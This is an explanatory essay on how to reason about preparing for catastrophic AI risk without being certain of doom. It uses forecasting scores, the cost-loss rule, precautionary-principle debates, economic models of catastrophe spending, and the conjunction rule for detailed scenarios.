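# Preparing for Catastrophic Risks Without Certainty of Doom

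## Preparing for a catastrophe you do not expect

Preparing for a catastrophe means giving up money, effort or freedom now to protect against a loss that may never come. People mostly do this for events they do not expect. Households insure against fires they will probably never have, and governments store vaccines for outbreaks that may not happen for a generation. When the danger is very large, though, people tend to confuse preparing for it with expecting it. They hear a call for precautions as a prediction, and treat doubt about the prediction as a reason not to take them. This happened in the argument over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2026, in front of a very large audience.

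On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. He had spent three years training language models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

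Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this figure is Hubinger's own and does not commit Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* records that both men also said current models pose no threat of extinction, a qualification that spread much less widely. They fear later systems, which might improve themselves faster than people can supervise.

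Later that month The Irish Times asked why anyone should invest in a pension under such odds. If the chance of an AI catastrophe within the decade is exactly 10%, the saver has a 90% chance, as far as AI is concerned, of surviving the decade and needing something to live on afterwards. If the danger is the same every year, it reduces the expected value of the pension by about 1.05% a year, because 0.9895 multiplied by itself ten times gives 0.9. An expensive investment fund charges about that much in fees. Fees of that size may justify saving a little less, but they hardly justify saving nothing for retirement.

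A government faces a different decision with the same 10% estimate. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-ten chance of losing all of them means 800 million expected deaths, and someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is ten times too high still gets 80 million. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. The article adds that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, which may well be true but would not reassure the passengers.

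Another difference between the two decisions is that a safety rule for AI companies might lower the chance of catastrophe. Cancelling a pension doesn't change that chance, and it leaves the saver poorer if they survive. Public action is therefore necessary when the chance is 10%, even though that is far too low to justify giving up a pension.

### What a number like 10% means

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, which is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. You can find your own credences by comparing bets. For example, if you would rather bet on a ten-sided die landing on 1 than on rain tomorrow, for the same prize, your credence in rain is below 0.1. This method works badly for extinction because nobody would be alive to receive the prize.

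A single 10% forecast is hard to fault whether or not the event happens, but anyone can check a series of forecasts against the outcomes. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

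Take ten towns on ten rivers, and suppose that one of them floods this year. Four forecasters would score as follows.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every town | 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 90% for every town | 9 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.01 = 7.30 | 0.73 |
| 0% for every town | 9 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 50% for two towns, one of which floods; 0% for the other eight | 2 × 0.25 + 8 × 0 = 0.50 | 0.05 |

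The alarmist who said 90% scores very badly. The forecaster who picked out two towns scores best because she knew more about the rivers. She is no better calibrated than the forecaster who said 10% for every town: half of the towns she put at 50% flooded and none of those she put at 0% did, while one town in ten flooded overall. Forecasts of 10% and 0% score almost the same. Even if every town really has a 10% chance of flooding, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten floods and the person who ruled floods out gets a perfect score, so it takes a long record to tell a sensible 10% from a complacent 0%.

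There is no record of past human extinctions to judge forecasts by. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested vague experts by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. The economist Tim Harford observes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everybody. If people are still alive in 2036, someone who gave extinction by then a 10% chance will score 0.01, and someone who called it impossible will score 0, where 0 is perfect. That difference will be almost no evidence of which of them reasoned better.

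Numbers like Hubinger's are informally called P(doom), or someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Deadlines also vary and are easy to mix up. The Irish Times attributed Hubinger's 10% to the "whistleblower" and gave it Coxon's deadline, the next football World Cup in 2030. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, 10% in ten years is roughly 4% by that World Cup, and less if the danger can only come from systems that do not exist yet.

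P(doom) also differs from belief in any particular scenario, or specific account of how events could unfold. Pressed to say how AI would end humanity, Coxon mentioned a synthetic virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media, which covers world politics, found the answer unclear and the whole argument vague. The criticism of the scenarios is fair, but someone can doubt both of Coxon's examples and still worry about the general danger, which includes routes that nobody has described.

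### What fire insurance separates

A homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance has to judge how likely a fire is, how bad it would be, and what is worth doing about it now. Suppose her house is worth $300,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. Her expected loss is $300 a year, and the insurer charges $400 because it has costs to cover. On average she loses $100 a year by buying insurance, but she buys it because she can afford the premium and would be ruined by losing the house. She has a 97% chance of going thirty years without making a claim, which would not show that she had misjudged the risk.

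Whether a precaution against fire is worth taking depends on how likely the fire is, how bad the loss would be, what the precaution costs, and how much of the loss it prevents. A homeowner may leave her garden shed uninsured even if it is as likely to burn as her house, because losing it would only be a nuisance. She should have a smoke alarm even if she thinks insuring the house is a poor bargain, because an alarm costs about as much as a meal. Moving out would protect her from a house fire completely, but she does not consider it because it would cost too much.

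The comparison with AI has limits. Insurers have records of a great many fires, but there are no similar records for AI. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to figures like Hubinger's mainly because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. The answer to the first question is therefore much less certain than it is for houses. The answer to the third changes too. Insurance pays out after the loss, when nobody would be left to use the money, so the precautions that matter for extinction are those that make it less likely or catch the danger early, as fire codes and smoke alarms do for fires. A pension provides for a future in which the catastrophe hasn't happened, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone fears one.

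### Four attitudes and what people do about them

People have reacted to the September statements in roughly four ways. Some dismiss the catastrophe as too unlikely to take seriously. Others favor hedged readiness, which means preparing for the catastrophe in proportion to its probability and severity, without treating it as certain. A third group is nearly certain of doom unless the world changes course drastically. A fourth refuses to give a probability, usually because they think any figure would be invented.

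A person's precautions may not reveal which attitude they hold. Retirement saving offers a way to test this, because the news site Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how their fears had affected their finances. The table is based on Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement*, which summarises the answers. One detail about Krueger comes from Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish account of the same interviews.

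| Expert | Stated view | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction over the next century, unless humanity changes course | Keeps saving |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Keeps planning for it |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Stopped contributing about ten years ago |
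| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without adequate precautions | Has changed nothing |

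Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, is still saving. The time frame could be part of the explanation, since he speaks of a century and Soares of a decade. But if the risk is the same in every decade, a 99.9% chance of extinction over a century is about a 50% chance per decade, because halving the chance of survival ten times leaves about one in a thousand. Yampolskiy and Soares would then hold nearly the same credence about the next ten years, yet they have made opposite decisions about saving.

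They save for other reasons. Yampolskiy told Business Insider that there is still a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would prefer not to be poor if it happens. Mowshowitz wants security and peace of mind for his family. Gleave's worry about AI is itself a reason to save, because he expects that superintelligent AI could make it hard to earn a living. He has put part of his money into companies that stand to gain from AI and keeps about half in broad share indexes. According to Dagens PS, he says that if AI has little effect, he will lose money on those companies but have many working years to earn it back. This is a fairly pure form of hedged readiness, because it includes a plan for being wrong. Six people chosen by a news site are not a representative sample of the field, as Mint notes, repeating Business Insider's warning, but they are enough to show that we can't infer how likely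 someone thinks a catastrophe is from whether they have a pension account.

People who stop saving for retirement have not necessarily given up. In Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares says that he does not think extinction is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it. He wants an end to the training of general-purpose AI systems. Retirement savings would be useful only if humanity survives, and he has put his effort into work that might help it survive. Much the same belief led Coxon to leave Anthropic and Hubinger to stay. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Hubinger thinks that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he still leads the team that is looking for one.

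People who dismiss the risk vary just as much in the policies they support. GZERO Media says AI could "not really" kill us all and tells its readers to go on saving for retirement. But it also calls for an independent international body to govern AI, something like a global central bank, because it expects serious harm from cyberattacks and from people using AI to make weapons. Someone else who dismisses the risk could oppose all regulation. Opposing regulation does not imply dismissing the risk, however. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and a slower pace of development, President Trump rejected the idea because America might lose its lead over China. That objection is about the precaution's drawbacks, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

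People who decline to give a number also disagree about preparation. Harford suspects that trading P(doom) estimates may be a way to avoid serious conversations, and he wants those conversations to include how to prevent AI from killing everyone. Someone who shares his doubts about the numbers could just as easily decide that nothing is definite enough to act on. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower estimates are probably nearer the truth but that "we are clueless". She worries about preparation itself, and told The Irish Times that frightened people may give power to those who do not deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety.

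Tying belief too closely to preparation can lead to two mistakes. The first is to infer "it will happen" from "we should prepare". After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said that he would introduce legislation to ban superintelligence. He said that the builders of the technology admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", but a listener might suppose from the proposed ban that he expects extinction. The second mistake is to believe that only certainty justifies action. Advocates who believe this have a motive to sound certain, and the likely result is doomsday overconfidence, which is a higher credence in catastrophe, or in one account of it, than the evidence supports.

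The other mistake is to conclude that we need not prepare for a catastrophe because it probably will not happen. The Irish Times comes close to this, jokingly, when it ends by telling readers that the odds of humans still existing in 2030 are almost 90% and that they should make the most of it. The homeowner pays for fire insurance even though her odds of getting through the year without a fire are 99.9%.

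## How likely a catastrophe must be before a precaution pays

For the homeowner, a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire was enough to make insurance worth buying. A precaution that costs more or works less well is worth taking only if the danger is more likely. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for calculating how likely it must be, because people who use their forecasts must often decide whether to prepare for something that will probably not happen.

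### The cost–loss rule

*Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to work by Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on a road as one example. Suppose a town can grit its roads tonight at a cost C, and ice on untreated roads would cause a loss L in accidents and delays. If the town grits, it pays C whatever the weather does. If it doesn't, and the probability of ice is p, its average loss is p × L. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is more than C, which means p is more than C/L.

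If gritting costs $1,000 and ice would cost $20,000, then C/L is 5%. This is the town's threshold probability, the probability of a loss above which a precaution is worth its cost. Over a hundred nights with a 10% chance of ice on each, gritting every night costs $100,000, while never gritting costs about $200,000 because ice forms on about ten of the nights. Gritting every night therefore costs about half as much, even though it is unnecessary on about ninety of them.

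Grit prevents nearly all the harm from ice, but most precautions against catastrophes would prevent only some of it. Call the share they prevent e. A town that takes the precaution then pays C for certain and still suffers the rest of the loss, (1 − e) × L, with probability p. A town that does nothing pays p × L on average. The precaution saves p × e × L, so it is worth taking when

p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

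For example, a precaution that costs 1 million and prevents 40% of a 500 million loss has a threshold of 1 / (0.4 × 500), which is 0.5%. If the chance of the loss is 1%, the precaution saves 2 million on average, twice what it costs. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only 200,000.

The share of the loss that a precaution prevents matters as much as the probability of the catastrophe. If the same precaution prevented 4% of the loss instead of 40%, its threshold would rise from 0.5% to 5%. People mostly argue in public about the probability, but two people who agree that it is 3% can still disagree about the precaution if one thinks it would prevent 40% of the loss and the other thinks 4%.

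A precaution can prevent 40% of the expected loss by making the event 40% less likely or 40% less harmful. For extinction, only the reduction in probability counts. That reduction is often easier to estimate directly. A precaution that costs 1 million against a 500 million loss must lower the chance of the loss by at least 0.2 percentage points, so it can't be worth taking against a danger with a probability of only 0.1%.

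The probability and the cost must also cover the same period. If the precaution costs 1 million every year, the p in the rule is the chance per year. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1.05% a year, as in the pension example, and that is still above the 0.5% threshold.

Finally, L has to measure how bad the loss is for whoever bears it, which may be more than its dollar value. In dollars, the homeowner's threshold is $400 / $300,000, or about 0.13%, which is more than her chance of a fire. Insurance is still worth buying because the loss would ruin her. The town can rely on averages because it faces ice every winter, so its good and bad nights even out. A country facing a catastrophe it may not survive is more like the homeowner.

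### How much to prepare

Spending on a precaution can also be raised or lowered. The first million usually buys the most protection, and later millions buy less. Suppose each million prevents 40% of the remaining expected loss. The first then prevents 40% of the original expected loss, the second 24% and the third 14.4%. Another million is worth spending as long as it prevents more than a million in expected loss.

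| Chance of a 500 million loss | Expected loss with no precautions | Worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 million | Nothing |
| 1% | 5 million | 2 million |
| 10% | 50 million | 6 million |
| 90% | 450 million | 11 million |

Someone who is 90% sure of the loss should spend less than twice as much as someone who gives it a 10% chance, because the first few million buy the most protection and further spending adds little. The exact amounts depend on the assumption that each million removes 40% of the remaining risk. But wherever returns diminish like this, people with very different estimates of the probability can agree on most of the spending and disagree only about the last few million.

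### Proportionality, and precautions that do harm

Lawyers reached a similar idea in the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a danger before science has settled how large it is. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the European Union should apply the principle. The Commission wanted to balance the freedom of individuals and industry against the need to protect health and the environment. It said precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with earlier measures in similar cases. Officials should examine the benefits and drawbacks of both acting and doing nothing, and review the measures as new evidence comes in. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from disguising protectionism as precaution.

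These conditions don't set a threshold probability. The "chosen level of protection" is a political decision, so two governments could respond differently to the same evidence and both be acting proportionately. In the cost–loss rule, a government that chooses a high level of protection is putting a high value on L. But because officials must weigh inaction as well as action, they may not treat the absence of proof as a reason to do nothing, or the possibility of harm as a sufficient reason for any measure they like.

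The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more exact account in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions. Suppose a government forbids anything with a scientifically plausible route to mass death, and therefore bans all laboratory research on dangerous viruses. Its rule also forbids the ban, which has a plausible route to mass death because the next natural pandemic might arrive before anyone has a vaccine. The government would have to require stronger evidence of harm, and then check whether the rule still forbids the research or the ban.

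Steel was answering the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because they all carry some risk. People overlook this when they notice the danger a precaution guards against but not the dangers it creates. The cost–loss rule can account for this objection if C includes the precaution's expected harm. If the 1 million precaution also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a 500 million loss, its real cost is 1.5 million and its threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.75%. If that chance is 1 in 100, the threshold is 3%.

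For advanced AI, the harm from precaution could be very large, because a country that gives up the technology also gives up any cures it would have produced. In lecture slides, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much risk people should accept from an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. When it is 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much. When it is 2, the dollar is worth four times as much, and when it is 3, eight times. Jones estimates that people with a risk aversion of 1 should accept a 33% chance of extinction. At 2 or 3, the acceptable chance falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from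 consuming more and would rather stay alive to enjoy what they have.

If the same AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, Jones finds that even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept a 25% chance of extinction. He assumes that people, who will die of something anyway, don't care whether it is cancer or AI. That assumption is easy to dispute, because extinction would also end the children and society that people who die of cancer leave behind. Anyone who cares about what outlasts them should accept much less than 25%. But the calculation does show that refusing the technology means giving up possible cures, and that those cures affect the threshold as much as the danger does.

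### What ordinary cost–benefit analysis justifies

Governments already put a price on reducing people's risk of death, for example when they decide whether to make a road safer. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, counting only American deaths.

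They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, and an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

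Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a US population of 330 million, that would save about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays at once, gets the whole benefit ten years later and discounts it by 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction they consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

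The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they give no evidence that the package would meet it. On their most cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large, and that the package would remove the same share of it, would put the benefit at about $65 billion, roughly a sixth of the package's cost.

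However, most of the package doesn't depend on such guesses, and someone who gives no credence to human extinction could support that part for its protection against pandemics like Covid-19. The costs that Shulman and Thornley list come to about $320 billion. Roughly $300 billion of this, or about $30 billion a year, is for stopping pandemics, with vaccines, protective equipment and a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater. Up to $10 billion is for AI, the source of more than half the risk on Ord's figures. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which makes the chance about 1% a year, so the measures would have to prevent one in five of them to justify their cost.

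In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers spending on AI risk alone and assumes that someone will build AI. His starting point is again the value of a life, at $10 million. At that value, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in reduced activity because of a disease that would kill about 0.3% of people. He admits that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

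In his model a country chooses how much to spend each year for a decade, and at the end of it the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The main version assumes the following:

- With no spending, the chance of extinction is 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of that chance.
- A whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of an average life is worth 180 years of consumption.
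- Future generations count for nothing.

The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year. If the chance of extinction is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. When Jones ran the model many times with randomly varied assumptions, the best amount averaged above 8%. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about 0.14% of GDP a year.

Jones's model also has a threshold. With the settings in the list, optimal spending is zero when the chance of extinction is below about 0.24%. Hardly anyone who worries about AI puts it that low. But nobody knows how much safety a year's GDP would buy, since nobody has tried spending anything like that much. If it removed 5% of the removable risk instead of half, the threshold would be about 3.2%, and a country that accepted Jones's 1% risk should spend nothing. He finds that mitigation isn't worthwhile mainly when the risk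 is low and spending is ineffective. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones doesn't claim to know exactly what the right number is. His results are best read as a reason to find out whether safety spending works, which would cost very little compared with 15.8% of GDP.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Jones's programme is so large that it would change what a country could afford to do about everything else. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this effect can make it wrong to prevent a catastrophe even when prevention is worth more than it costs.

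Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption later. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Risk aversion is set at 2, so the badness of each period is 1 divided by consumption, and a lower total is better.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | 1 + 4 = 5.00 |
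| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 1.54 + 3.08 = 4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | 2.37 + 2.37 = 4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe, and preventing each one costs 35%, so each precaution passes an ordinary cost–benefit test when considered separately. Yet the best choice is to prevent only one because, as Martin and Pindyck put it, benefits add but costs multiply. After paying to prevent the first catastrophe, people have less left, so giving up another 35% hurts more.

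They also find that one danger makes it more valuable to prevent another. Society would pay at most 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one, but up to 40% if there were a second, because people who may be poorer anyway can less afford a further loss. It also isn't always right to deal with the worst danger before considering the others. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the best plan is to ignore the worst, which is expensive to prevent, and pay to prevent the other two.

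Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing any one of them on its own would be worth more than it costs. With a risk aversion of 2, however, society should prevent only five and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With a risk aversion of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The list changes because more risk-averse people care most about the largest losses. In these estimates, a climate catastrophe is much less likely than bioterrorism, at 0.4% a year against 4%, but it reduces consumption by a fifth on average. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, and many readers will dislike a method that can favor accepting the risk of a climate catastrophe. The dependence on risk aversion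 matters more than the particular list, because no measurement can settle how averse to risk a society ought to be.

A government can judge a small project by itself with the ordinary rule, because a programme that costs 0.14% of GDP leaves people about as rich as before. If it spent 15.8% of GDP on AI risk, it would have to reconsider everything else it does about pandemics and war. But even small projects add up. Suppose society faces many independent dangers, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. It should prevent seventeen of them if risk aversion is 2, but only six if risk aversion is 4.

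### When the stakes are enormous

Under the cost–loss rule, the threshold falls as the loss grows. If the loss is large enough, the threshold is practically zero and any precaution seems worth taking. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting only the lives of people alive now or soon. Many longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, also count all the people who would never be born if humanity died out. There could be so many of them that a tiny reduction in the risk would justify extreme sacrifices today. Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out.

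*Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom based on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the difficulty. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and use magical powers to reward him. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will deliver. If the mugger promises something worth more than $100 trillion, the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds $100. If Pascal thinks the chance is even smaller, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it.

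Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers disagree about why. Perhaps the more lives a stranger claims he can save, the less Pascal should believe him, though this works only if his credence falls fast enough to offset the larger promise. Perhaps there is a limit to how good or bad anything can be, and near that limit it hardly matters whether a disaster kills one billion people or two billion. Or perhaps we should ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. But if a catastrophe has a thousand possible causes, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, applying Buffon's threshold to each cause separately would mean ignoring a total risk of about 1%.

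Pascal also has a practical reason to keep his wallet. He has no idea whether paying would help, since some other magician is about as likely to punish people who pay muggers. When a danger is that speculative, the e in the cost–loss rule might just as well be negative.

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a Homeland Security News Wire commentary, applies a similar criticism to the AI debate. It argues that almost any cost looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction, although "the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability". The criticism is right about arguments that rest on severity alone, but it has less force against Hubinger, who claims a probability above 10%, or Jones, whose calculation starts from 1%. These figures may be wrong, but people deal with risks in this range when they buy insurance or decide whether to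 have an operation, and anyone who disputes the figures needs to argue that the true ones are lower.

The commentary's example is a good model of how to treat an extreme danger whose probability is unclear. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it couldn't, because the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. The effort this took was trivial compared with the lives at stake, so even a tiny probability of disaster justified it. Only a much higher probability would have justified giving up the bomb during a war with Nazi Germany.

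In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman arrived at a problem similar to Pascal's mugging. When we are unsure how sensitive the climate is and have little data on extremes, the probability of very bad outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up nearly everything it has to reduce the risk, however unlikely the worst outcomes are. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

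In Martin and Pindyck's model, a small increase in the average loss from a catastrophe can make its average badness infinite. With a risk aversion of 4, the badness of an outcome is 1 divided by the cube of the fraction of consumption that remains, so losing half of consumption is eight times as bad as losing none. In their estimates, a climate catastrophe takes away 20% of consumption on average, and its average badness is 4. If the average loss were 24.4%, with the same kind of distribution, the average badness would be 31. At 25% it would be infinite. Nobody can measure the average loss from a climate catastrophe that precisely, and Martin and Pindyck have to assume that the tails are thin enough to keep the answer finite.

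William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and losing the last of our consumption is infinitely bad. People don't behave as if anything were infinitely bad, since they accept a small risk of death to cross a road. Nordhaus also noted that a catastrophe in his own climate model requires the combination of a very sensitive climate, very high damage from warming, and governments that fail to respond as the evidence comes in.

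Nordhaus is right that the infinity disappears once we stop assuming that outcomes can be infinitely bad. In the example with the 25% loss, if no outcome counts as worse than losing 99% of consumption, the average badness is about 15. But such a limit doesn't always rescue ordinary cost–benefit analysis. If the average loss is a third, the same limit gives an average badness of about 300, and moving the limit to 99.9% raises this to about 3,000. Weitzman accepted that some limit exists but argued that the answer depends mainly on where we put it, which we hardly know. For human extinction, Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, sets the limit at the value that people place on their own lives. This choice is defensible and makes their sums finite, but it is as much a moral decision as an economic one.

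### Whether over-preparing costs less than under-preparing

In debates about AI, people often use a shorter argument that needs no precise probabilities. They say we should prepare because being unprepared for a catastrophe would lose us far more than the money we would waste on preparing if none came.

This argument is the cost–loss rule with the probability left out. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, O the cost of preparing for nothing, and U the extra loss from failing to prepare. Preparing is better on average when p × U is more than (1 − p) × O, so the threshold for p is O / (O + U). If U is 99 times O, the threshold is 1%. The argument is therefore a sound reason to act on fairly low probabilities, but not on every probability, however low, and it depends on counting O honestly.

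*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the policy research organisation RAND, compares the risks of being unprepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the costs of preparing too early. It defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Large language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might regulate in a panic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and for ways to test and monitor AI systems, all of which it can use anyway.

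But money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Early or badly designed rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, and can concentrate power by making it harder to publish AI models openly. They can also block defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because they come slowly and fall on many people, and as Sarma and colleagues observe, nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued. They add that, taken to extremes, the asymmetry can justify almost any level of spending, since someone can defend each further precaution by pointing to a catastrophe.

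If these objections are right, O is larger than it looks. If it is ten times as large as the precaution's advocates think, a threshold of 1% becomes one of about 9%. How much this matters depends on the precaution. Training people to test AI systems costs little and is useful in any case, so O is small. Sarma and colleagues apply the asymmetry to precautions of this kind. They want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building test facilities too soon. Halting AI development for ten years has a much larger O, and the general claim that over-preparing does little harm doesn't show that a halt would do little harm.

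Defenders of strong precautions can answer that extinction is irreversible, while a government can repeal a bad rule. This is a good reason to prefer precautions that are easy to undo, and the European Commission's requirement to review measures serves the same purpose. But some of the harms of delay are also permanent. If AI would have cured a disease during a decade-long halt, lifting the halt would not help the people who had already died of that disease.

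## Why a detailed scenario is less likely than the danger it illustrates

The homeowner's insurer pays whether a fire starts in the toaster or the chimney, so she needs to consider the chance of a fire from any cause. The probability in the cost–loss rule also covers every way the loss could happen. But people usually hear about a catastrophe through a story about just one way it could happen. They may overestimate the catastrophe's probability if the story convinces them, or stop worrying about the danger altogether if they find a flaw in the story.

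### Every detail lowers the probability

A fire that starts in the kitchen can't be more likely than a fire, because every kitchen fire is a fire. This is an example of the conjunction rule: the probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either one. The exact figure is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability that B is true if A is. That second probability can't be more than 1, so adding B to a story that already includes A never makes the story more likely and usually makes it less likely.

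Suppose a story about the future has ten details, each 80% likely, and that they are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the likelihood of the others. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A reader who checks the details one by one will find each of them believable, yet there is an 89% chance that at least one is false. With twenty such details, the chance that the whole story is true is about 1%.

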